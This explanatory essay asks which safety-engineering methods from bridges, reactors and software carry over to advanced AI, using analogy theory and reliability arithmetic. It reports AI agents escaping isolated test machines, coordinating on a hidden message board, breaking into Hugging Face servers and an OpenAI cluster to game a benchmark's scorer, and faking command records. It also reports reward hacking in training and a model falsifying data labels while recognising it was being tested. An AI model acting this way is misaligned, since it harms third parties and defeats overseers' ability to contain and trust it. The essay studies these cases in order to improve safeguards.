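# When safety-engineering analogies transfer to advanced AI

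## What an engineering analogy claims and how to test it

Safety engineering is the practice of preventing harm from systems that people build, such as aircraft, bridges, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the field's record. One common argument is that we made reactors safe, so we can make AI safe. Such arguments usually concern advanced AI, meaning systems that plan and act across many domains at or above the level of human experts.

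Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, drew an analogy to jet engines while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (Geo News, *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*). Engineers later made turbojets very reliable, and he expects the same of AI. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he credited the safety of airliners to decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering.

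The short version of the reactor analogy leaves out the methods that make reactors safe. The nuclear safety engineer Sofia Guerra describes some of them in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*. She says nuclear energy is safe because people spend a great deal of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. Both methods depend on facts about reactors. A licence protects the public only while the running plant matches the design that the regulator examined. Engineers can learn from an accident only if they are still able to investigate it afterwards, and if the next plant is similar enough for the lesson to apply. The safety record of reactors alone doesn't show whether the corresponding facts hold for AI.

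Some comparisons with engineering recommend an action or set a standard rather than make a prediction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a recommendation in 2021 when he wrote that the field would succeed if it adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. New Lines Institute (2026) used aircraft, cars and nuclear technology as a standard. Citing a National Academies report, it argued that machine learning falls short of that standard and that its gains on benchmarks come without matching guarantees of reliability. A standard can be right for AI even if the methods that met it in other fields do not work on AI.

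In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a tank of flammable gas under pressure. A failure is an event in which a part or a whole system stops doing what it should. A safeguard is a device, rule or person that keeps a hazard from causing harm, or limits the harm. A safety margin is the amount by which a design's strength exceeds the greatest load its engineers expect.

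Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe the work of safety engineers as identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the total risk. The related field of reliability engineering deals with long-term equipment failure. Its tools, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), include statistics, the investigation of accidents and near misses, and maintenance planning. Some writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude other work that aims to reduce harm, such as governance proposals and philosophical work on what AI systems should aim at. They accept that much technical AI research, including methods for detecting anomalous inputs, does count as safety engineering. Classifying a method this way does not show whether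 it works on a new kind of system.

### How arguments by analogy work

Philosophers call the familiar thing in an analogy the source and the thing under discussion the target. In the opening argument, the reactor is the source and AI is the target. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form of an argument by analogy. The source and target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too.

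In 1921, John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for sorting the evidence for an analogy. The positive analogy is the known similarities between the source and the target, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the source that the target may or may not share. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, arranged these in a table with one column for each domain. The rows show how the source resembles the target, and the columns show how features within one domain depend on one another, such as how a reactor's physics makes its behaviour calculable.

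Judging an analogy by counting similarities gives absurd results, because irrelevant similarities add no support, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Peter Achinstein. The relations "has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, have the same logical structure. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Irrelevant differences don't weaken an analogy either, so "AI is not made of steel" is no objection to comparing AI with bridges.

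Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known similarities and the feature inferred from them. She also rejected an analogy once the target was found to lack an essential property of the source. Physicists had compared heat to a flowing fluid, but conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so Hesse considered the comparison unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved.

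Paul Bartha objects that what counts as essential depends on the argument. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and a mathematician might conjecture by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many deep ways, but the conjecture is reasonable as long as no ingredient of the proof about rectangles is known to lack a counterpart in three dimensions. Bartha therefore requires a clear connection, in the source, between the known similarities and the conclusion. He also requires that there be no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that breaks this connection in the target.

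Even a good analogy may support only a modest conclusion. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that it might share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed rods. He knew of no mechanism linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, and he recommended doing the experiment. An analogy of that strength is a reason to investigate a safety method for AI, but relying on the method in a system that could do great harm requires stronger evidence.

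### The transfer test

Bartha's conditions yield a practical test for borrowed safety methods. The analyst identifies the method's enabling assumption, which is the fact about its original field that the method depends on, and then checks whether some feature of AI removes that fact. The method transfers if the assumption also holds for AI.

The same industry can offer some methods that transfer to AI and others that do not, and a general verdict on "the aviation analogy" would hide the difference. In *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that most lessons from aviation and medicine will not transfer, because people understand those domains well enough to write useful checklists, which is mostly not true of AI research. The same contributor thought that aviation's culture of reporting mistakes was worth importing.

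In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Steven Byrnes wrote out the assumptions behind a larger set of practices, partly in reply to Achiam. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) Byrnes had worked as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe into the sun's corona. The engineers knew exactly what the product had to do and in what conditions. They had models that predicted its performance from its components' tolerances, and they checked the models against simulations and physical tests that produced large amounts of data. An AI system that founds and runs an innovative company meets none of these conditions, because part of its value comes from doing things nobody thought to specify.

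Byrnes calls such practices the bare minimum for getting a new system right the first time, but says that nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI. One reader replied that rigorous methods could still secure narrower goals, such as a very high rate of success on a specific task. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. Both have a point, because a method may transfer for a limited claim about a present system and fail for a broad claim about a later one. A verdict on whether a method transfers is therefore of little use unless it specifies the claim and the system.

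If an enabling assumption fails, the analogy no longer gives a reason to trust the method, but this does not show that AI is dangerous. Engineers may restore the missing condition, perhaps by restricting what the system can do, or they may find a different method. Alarming comparisons need the same scrutiny. Someone who likens AI to an escaped virus should be able to name the facts that make viruses hard to contain and show that AI shares them.

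### Six features of advanced AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) names three "unusual difficulties" that advanced AI poses and most technologies do not. They are barriers to understanding (predicting the behaviour of a system more capable than the people studying it), adversarial dynamics (testing a system that may try to look safe) and stakes of error (making mistakes that grow harder to contain). His argument is about later systems, which would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

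Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a longer list in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has ten contrasts between nuclear weapons and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), some about the technology and others about the society around it.

Six of the differences between nuclear weapons and advanced AI are about the technology. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not replicate themselves, improve themselves or make their own plans. Their science is well understood, so engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a weapon will be before they build it. And most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors to rebuild.

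Three more contrasts are about society. Venture-backed companies are not increasing the world's nuclear stockpiles tenfold each year. People generally agree that nuclear weapons kill when they go off. The major powers treat nuclear war as a real possibility and work to avoid it. The remaining contrast, that nuclear weapons are hard to replicate, belongs partly to each group, because a laboratory that makes one warhead cannot field 100,000 copies a week later and no industry is trying to rent out the means of making them.

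Sorting the contrasts matters because properties of the technology affect whether a safety method would work if people applied it, while properties of the society affect whether anyone will apply it. A law or treaty can change the society's properties without any change to the machine. The contrast about scientific understanding is a borderline case, since researchers could come to understand AI systems much better than they do now.

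Six features of the technology are enough to test most of the borrowed methods. In these definitions, an overseer is any person, institution or tool that checks a system and can correct or stop it.

| Feature | Definition | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial intelligence | The system can search for ways around a safeguard when doing so serves its objective. | Carlsmith: adversarial dynamics. Yudkowsky and Soares: weapons do not make plans. |
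| Opacity | Engineers cannot predict the system's behaviour from knowledge of its parts. | Carlsmith: barriers to understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares: the science of weapons is well understood. |
| Generality | Nobody can list the system's uses and possible actions in advance. | Byrnes: no exact specification of what the system should do. |
| Self-modification | The system changes itself, or helps to build its successor, after an assessment of its safety. | Yudkowsky and Soares: weapons do not improve themselves. |
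| Speed | The system acts, or its capabilities grow, faster than its overseers can respond. | Byrnes: decisions too fast and numerous for humans to follow. |
| Capability advantage | The system is better than its overseers at the tasks on which oversight depends. | Carlsmith: barriers to understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares: weapons are not smarter than humanity. |

These features come in degrees, and a system can have one without the others. For example, a simple trading program may act far faster than any supervisor, even though its code is fully understandable. We need evidence to determine whether a current AI system has a given feature, and we can only forecast whether later systems will have it.

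The table omits Carlsmith's stakes of error because they describe the consequences of a failure, which depend on the system's surroundings as well as on the system. They matter mainly to one method, learning from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a nuclear plant explodes, people elsewhere can learn from it, but that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence. LeCun, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, expects "a process of iterative refinement" in which mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. Both sides agree that trial and error requires survivable mistakes, but they disagree about whether mistakes with AI will be survivable.

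Yudkowsky and Soares also consider two ways AI could be easier to make safe than a nuclear power plant. Engineers cannot choose the physics of a reactor, but developers who fully understood their work could make many choices about how an AI system thinks. AI can also help with safety research, a point they attribute to people in the industry. They give neither advantage much weight, because they think nobody is close to the understanding that such control would require and that AI's help will not matter much without a good way to evaluate proposed solutions. These objections depend on the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of judging an expert's work, so progress on either problem would weaken them.

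### An objection to analogies in general

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies when they discuss AI risk. He objected that comparisons offered as illustrations end up serving as arguments, and give the impression of a specific, credible model of AI where none exists. People can also easily choose comparisons for effect. One popular comparison likens training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem affectionate but still maul its keeper as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal should not be a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee comparison shows that misbehaviour is logically possible, but denied that it shows misbehaviour is likely. He thinks an analogy can serve as evidence when it belongs to a reference class, a set of comparable cases that can be used to estimate how often something happens. Even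 then, the argument is weak until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, not only the convenient ones.

This is a sound objection to the reactor argument as people usually state it, and to many of the frightening comparisons. The transfer test answers much of it by requiring the model that Barnett finds missing. Choosing between the chimpanzee and the retriever as analogies requires explaining what makes the dog safe to keep. Plausible reasons include generations of breeding for tameness and the owner's ability to restrain the animal. The next questions are whether AI developers select for good conduct as reliably, and whether overseers could restrain a system that misbehaved. The dispute is then about training methods and the capability advantage.

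Part of the objection still holds, because answers about systems that nobody has built are forecasts. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that his view, in which people deliberately shape AI systems to fill human roles and progress is gradual, is also a forecast. Experiments on present systems can constrain such forecasts only to the extent that later systems resemble present ones. Reasoning from present systems to later ones is itself an analogy, with assumptions to check.

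## Adversarial intelligence and the safety margins of bridges

Bridges are a good first case for the transfer test because bridge engineers write their safety method and most of its assumptions in a few lines of mathematics. The method gives each part of a bridge a safety margin large enough to make failure very unlikely. Whether a similar margin could protect people from an AI system depends mainly on whether the system has adversarial intelligence and can look for a way around the margin.

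### How engineers set the margin

Engineers compare two quantities for each part of a bridge. The load, S, is the force that traffic, wind and the bridge's own weight put on the part. The resistance, R, is the greatest force the part can bear. The part fails if S exceeds R. Engineers know neither quantity exactly, because trucks differ in weight and pieces of steel differ in strength.

Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a chapter of the California transport department's design manual, describes how engineers have handled this uncertainty. For decades they divided a part's strength by a single factor of safety, such as 1.82 for structural steel in tension, which they chose mostly by experience and judgement. A newer American code, first adopted in 1994, treats load and resistance as random quantities, estimates the distribution of each, and sets the design rules so that the two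 distributions overlap very little.

Nowak and Szerszen (2000), in *Structural reliability as applied to highway bridges*, describe how researchers estimate the load on a bridge and its resistance. For the load, they weigh trucks on real roads and extrapolate from the heaviest ones to the greatest load on a bridge in 50 to 75 years. Traffic varies greatly from place to place, so the writers of national codes use data from roads with many heavy vehicles. For the resistance, researchers test materials and whole components, measure existing bridges and run simulations. They then adjust the calculated strength for variation in the material, errors in fabrication and approximations in the calculation.

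The reliability index, β (beta), measures how well the design separates the two quantities:

β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The top of the fraction is the average margin between resistance and load. The variances, var R and var S, measure the spread of resistance and load, and the square root of their sum is the standard deviation of the margin. The index is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, the point at which the part fails. If load and resistance are both normally distributed, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

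Suppose a girder has a mean resistance of 200 units and a mean load of 100, each with a standard deviation of 20. Each variance is 400, so the square root of their sum is about 28.3, and β is 100 / 28.3, or about 3.5. The probability of failure is about 2 in 10,000. If engineers raise the mean resistance to 240 and change nothing else, β rises to about 4.9 and the probability falls to about 4 in 10 million. Making the girder a fifth stronger makes failure roughly 500 times less likely, which is why margins are an attractive safety method.

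The American code's target β is 3.5. According to Caltrans, its writers calculated β for a large sample of existing designs and chose 3.5 because it was typical of them. The target therefore rests on a long record of bridges that stood up. It also applies to a single member. Aspire (2008), a bridge-engineering magazine, explains that when one girder starts to give way, its neighbours take over part of the load, so 2 in 10,000 is not the failure probability of a whole bridge. Nowak and Szerszen put β for a whole structure about 2 higher than for its components.

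### Why the margin depends on loads that do not search

The bridge code treats load and resistance as "statistically independent random variables", in Caltrans' words. The weight of the next truck has nothing to do with whether a particular weld has cracked, and wind and traffic are not aimed at weak joints. The safety margin depends on this assumption. The formula for β adds the variances of load and resistance, which gives the variance of the margin only when the two are uncorrelated.

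Suppose the girder's load and resistance were perfectly negatively correlated instead of independent, so that the load was always heaviest when the resistance was lowest. The standard deviation of the margin would then be 20 + 20 = 40, β would be 2.5, and the probability of failure would be about 6 in 1,000. The girder would be about thirty times more likely to fail than before, even though the steel and the traffic were the same.

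Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it still assumes loads from ordinary traffic. Someone who wanted the bridge to fall could bring a load that no survey had recorded, or combine loads that rarely coincide. Under the code, engineers check a bridge separately against earthquakes, collisions, ice and floods because two such events are extremely unlikely to happen together by chance, but a saboteur could wait for a flood before attacking.

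Searching for faults can turn a rare fault into a likely failure. Suppose one condition in a million makes a safeguard fail. In 1,000 random uses, the probability of meeting at least one bad condition is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or about 0.001. For a searcher who tries ten million conditions, the probability is about 0.99995, even though the fault is equally rare. To reduce the searcher's probability to 0.001, engineers would have to make bad conditions ten thousand times rarer, and a searcher who made ten thousand times as many attempts would cancel that improvement.

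This example assumes a blind search. A searcher who learns from each failed attempt needs fewer attempts, so the rarity of the conditions that defeat the safeguard gives little protection. The safeguard then depends on whether the searcher can reach any of those conditions.

Limiting the number of attempts can restore some of the protection. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but if a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, a thief guessing at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the PIN. Developers can similarly limit an AI system's attempts if they notice the early ones and stop the system. Without that monitoring, the system can keep trying until it succeeds.

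Engineers already use guards, fences, cameras and background checks to protect bridges and nuclear plants from intelligent attackers who search for weaknesses. But those attackers are always people, and the bridge or reactor does nothing to help them. An AI system may itself search for weaknesses in its safeguards. It can look for a way past them while doing its work, using the access that work requires. An objective that is easier to reach without the safeguards is enough to lead it to do this, even if it isn't hostile to anyone.

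### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed that current AI systems can search in this way. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an AI agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) must use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had not given them internet access or any approved way to contact one another. Some got around these restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

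OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. The second was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read records that the company supplied.

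OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

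The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified vulnerability. Agents on the message board soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for information about the scorer, which they hoped to find at Hugging Face.

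METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In 97 cases the agent showed interest in the scorer, and in 89 it also hoped to find a solution or the records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, but they did establish that the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores. An overseer who knew how the test really worked could therefore not have predicted from that which safeguards the agents would try to get around, because the agents acted on a false belief about the test.

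Details in both reports fit the arithmetic of search. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort drove most of the incident. The agents also pooled their results, so a discovery by one was soon available to hundreds. METR found that 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly joined it. A developer who estimated the chance of a single isolated agent getting out would have greatly underestimated the danger, because the attempts that mattered were those of the whole group.

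Accounts differ on what the agents intended. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write the company's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also described the models as trying to solve the evaluation, without malicious intent. Fortune suggested that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating, but METR's later findings contradict that. Its investigators read the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts) and found many statements that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task. One agent acknowledged this and carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". These findings are compatible with Carreira's account, since an agent can know that it is breaking the rules without wanting to do damage.

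Ethical objections stopped some agents. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to join the attack because it was clearly unethical. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched roughly 1,300 records and found three to six in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, but none of those agents tried to.

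The incident shows that some current systems have adversarial intelligence in the sense defined above, but not that the models had a lasting aim of their own or would have injured people to reach one. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances and how their behaviour arose in training.

Some of the findings about intent are also less reliable than the counts of agents and messages. METR saw frequent reasoning about how to get past automated security checks, but very little about how to avoid detection by people. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did much of the reading of the agents' records, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. About 7% of the records also contained commands or results that agents had faked.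 All the fakes the investigators found were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out better ones.

OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. In later experiments, it found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own tests of an incident it already understood, but they are good evidence that the conditions a model runs under affect the risk. A hundredfold reduction works like a larger safety margin. It helps a great deal if the number of runs stays fixed, but much less if developers run 100 times as many agents and nobody stops the first one that misbehaves.

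### The security mindset

Defending systems against intelligent attackers requires what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, which involves thinking about how to make things fail. He distinguishes this from good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make things work. His example is a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

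A bridge engineer has to show that a design withstands the expected loads, while a defender has to show that a design survives every attack within the attacker's reach. A thousand failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail. The designer's own failure to find a flaw is especially weak evidence, because anyone can design a system that they cannot break themselves.

The security mindset also makes people take small anomalies seriously. On 4 July, four days before the agents set up the message board they used in the attack, heavy agent activity crashed an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased an earlier message board that agents had created there. Another OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI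 says the board was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. Evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to communicate.

A repair of this kind is usually enough on a bridge, because steel does not search for another place to crack after an engineer fixes a weld. OpenAI's repair closed one route, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others.

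There is real evidence that machine-learning systems tolerate many changes in how people build them. Developers can double the training data or the size of a model and it will usually still work, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks twice the intended size would probably explode. Some critics cite this difference as a reason to think the security mindset suits AI badly. But a developer who doubles the training data is not searching for the most damaging change, so the example is evidence of robustness to accidents and ordinary variation. It would bear on adversarial intelligence if training were equally good at correcting small flaws in a system's aims, which is a separate claim.

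### Whether AI will be an adversary

A common argument for expecting adversarial AI is that resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to get around its overseers. Optimists reply that training can produce a system that is not adversarial. They argue that if a program is looking for ingenious ways to harm its users, its makers have made a serious, avoidable mistake.

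The optimists also use a bridge analogy. Most physically possible arrangements of steel and concrete would fall down at once, but almost all newly finished bridges stay up because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, they argue, even if most possible AI systems would be adversarial, we can infer little from that about the systems developers will actually build.

That is a good answer to an argument that only counts possible designs, but it leaves open whether AI developers can choose designs as well as bridge engineers do. The bet on the new bridge is safe because engineers can predict loads and strengths, and because the code's target was based on bridges that had already performed well. AI developers have long experience with systems too weak to get past serious safeguards, but very little with systems that can.

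Training can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its internal model and found this had happened with agents that increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward agents that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. If this works on tasks the training did not cover, it will support the optimists, since a system that stops when a task is broken should be less likely to search for a way around it.

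Some optimists also count it as evidence that the boundless pursuit of power many people predicted has not appeared. The July incident partly supports them. Two-thirds of the 100 agents whose reasoning METR classified showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which is a form of power-seeking, but in the records this interest is tied to scores on an assigned test and to helping other agents with theirs. This limited objective still led hundreds of agents to get through barriers that OpenAI had tested beforehand.

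Whichever side is right about the odds, a safety argument cannot assume that an AI system is non-adversarial, because that is what its developers are trying to achieve and what they most need to show. A bridge engineer can assume that the wind does not search for weaknesses, because nobody has reason to doubt it and no design choice could change it. Whether an AI system searches for them, however, depends on how its developers trained it and what they ask it to do.

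They could try to show directly that the system would not look for a way around its safeguards, although good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. Alternatively, they could show that the safeguards hold even if the system does look for a way around them. That requires a deliberate search for failures, with at least as much skill and as many attempts as the system could bring. This standard is realistic for a present system of modest ability, but it becomes harder to meet as systems improve, because the testers have to match a better searcher.

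The load and resistance model still works for the parts of AI where nothing is searching for weaknesses. A company can sample expected demand to estimate how often its servers will be overloaded, or sample handwritten forms to estimate how often a model will misread them. Sampling cannot support a claim such as "the chance that this agent leaves its sandbox is 2 in 10,000" if the sampled tasks gave the agent no reason to leave. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up about a fifth of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a trial that used only solvable tasks would probably have given little warning.

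## Opacity and the evidence that engineers rely on

Bridge engineers can estimate a girder's chance of failure at 2 in 10,000 without load-testing 10,000 girders, because they rely on mechanics as well as tests to predict how the finished girder will behave. With an opaque system, engineers cannot make such predictions and have to rely almost entirely on tests.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes how engineers made predictions about safety-critical electronics by working out how each component could fail, then tracing how a fault would spread through the system and cause a dangerous action. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers reason in a similar way when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says these engineers break a claim about the whole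 system into claims about its components and support each with design checks, tests or formal proofs. This works because engineers understand the components well and the same inputs produce the same outputs.

### Searching for a system that works

Carlsmith argues that machine learning replaces this kind of design with a search. Developers choose a network's general structure, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has, the training process and the measure of success. Training then adjusts the parameters step by step towards values that score well on that measure. Nobody chooses the individual parameters or knows beforehand what they will do together.

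Engineers design bridges, planes and rockets part by part using physical principles, which also let them predict how the finished object will behave in untested conditions. Training an AI system is a search for good performance that gives developers no such knowledge, so they have to experiment on the finished system to learn what it can do and how it might behave. Carlsmith adds that developers can train larger models, and probably sell them, without understanding them. Commercial pressure alone may therefore not lead developers to understand their models.

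Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a similar description of the company's own systems five years after Carlsmith's report. In *An Alien Mind*, he calls AI "grown more than designed" and says that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He also says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation (how a system applies what it learned in training to new situations), and he doubts that they will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Such a theory would help engineers predict how an AI system will behave in untested situations, as mechanics helps them predict how a bridge will respond to a wind that nobody has measured.

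Carlsmith concedes that some technologies may have become safe without much theory. Medicine is a plausible example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers learned how it works. Trials and experience could guide them because human bodies are fairly alike, and because a pill does not change between the trial and the pharmacy. Tests could justify trust in an AI system in the same way if they resembled its later use closely enough.

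He also doubts that understanding a system's mechanism would be enough. An agent much more sophisticated than humans might consider options that no human would, and people might fail to predict its behaviour even if they knew how it worked. For example, a programmer can read every line of a chess program and still be unable to foresee its next move. But the programmer knows the move will be legal, because the code generates only legal moves. Understanding a mechanism can therefore support a claim about the limits of a system's behaviour even when the exact behaviour can't be predicted. Nobody can yet identify a part of a large trained network that guarantees a comparable limit.

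### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Engineers can also miss something important in an object they designed part by part. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its designers had calculated the steady sideways push of much stronger winds, and the bridge could have withstood it. But they had not modelled how moving air would interact with the bridge's unusually light, narrow and flexible deck.

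On the morning of the collapse, the deck began to twist. Each twist changed the angle at which the wind met the deck, and the resulting forces made the next twist larger. The motion took energy from the steady wind faster than the structure could dissipate it, until the hangers snapped and the centre of the bridge fell into the water. Aircraft designers already knew this mechanism from wings and called it flutter. It doesn't fit a calculation that treats load and resistance as independent, because the bridge's own movement created the load that destroyed it.

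The designers' theory was correct for the loads it covered. It showed that the weight of the cables helps steady a long suspension bridge, which encouraged engineers to build thinner decks. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but designers in the 1930s paid little attention to those failures. A federal board of inquiry, whose members included the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, found that the bridge had been strong enough for all the static forces engineers normally considered.

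F. B. Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, began testing scale models of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge before it collapsed, because its deck had moved in waves ever since it was built. After the collapse, he tested models of the replacement in a wind tunnel. The new bridge opened in 1950 with a wider deck and deep, open trusses that let the wind through. Researchers later worked out equations for flutter in bridge decks, and wind-tunnel tests became routine for long bridges.

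This history weakens any simple contrast between bridges that engineers understand and AI that they don't. But the recovery after 1940 was possible because the same laws of airflow govern a scale model and a full-sized deck. Engineers could reproduce the failure at small scale and find out which changes prevented it. AI developers also experiment on small models, but Lee and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour can change qualitatively as it gets larger. Without a theory of which properties carry over, a result from a small model is weaker evidence about a large one.

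### What testing alone can prove

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. For a system that runs continuously, the corresponding limit after T hours without a failure is 3/T failures per hour.

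To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Even a perfect record is weak evidence about periods much longer than the test. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for T hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another T hours without failing.

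Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also found that extrapolating from a program's improvement as engineers fix its faults still requires excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that rigorous demonstrations of dependability were usually missing for software in the most critical roles. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their work.

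Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to show that it is safe. Suppose a tank overflows only if two valves both stick, and engineers test each valve 3,000 times without a failure. Each valve probably sticks less than once in 1,000 uses. If the valves fail independently, both will stick less than about once in a million uses. Engineers who knew nothing about the valves would need about three million tests of the whole tank to support the same claim. Developers of large neural networks are mostly in that position, because they do not know how to divide a network into parts with separate failure rates.

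AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a system at once. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But the 3/n rule assumes independent trials under the conditions of actual use, and a million copies attempting the same few tasks are not a million independent trials. The assumption also fails if people find uses that the testers did not think of, or if the system recognises the test and behaves differently.

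Test results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much this assumption matters. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified none. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate with that explanation is below 1.5 in 10,000. The rate without it was more than eleven times that limit, so applying the limit to both prompts would have been a serious error even though the calculation was correct.

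Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing and partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Reading a model's internal activity

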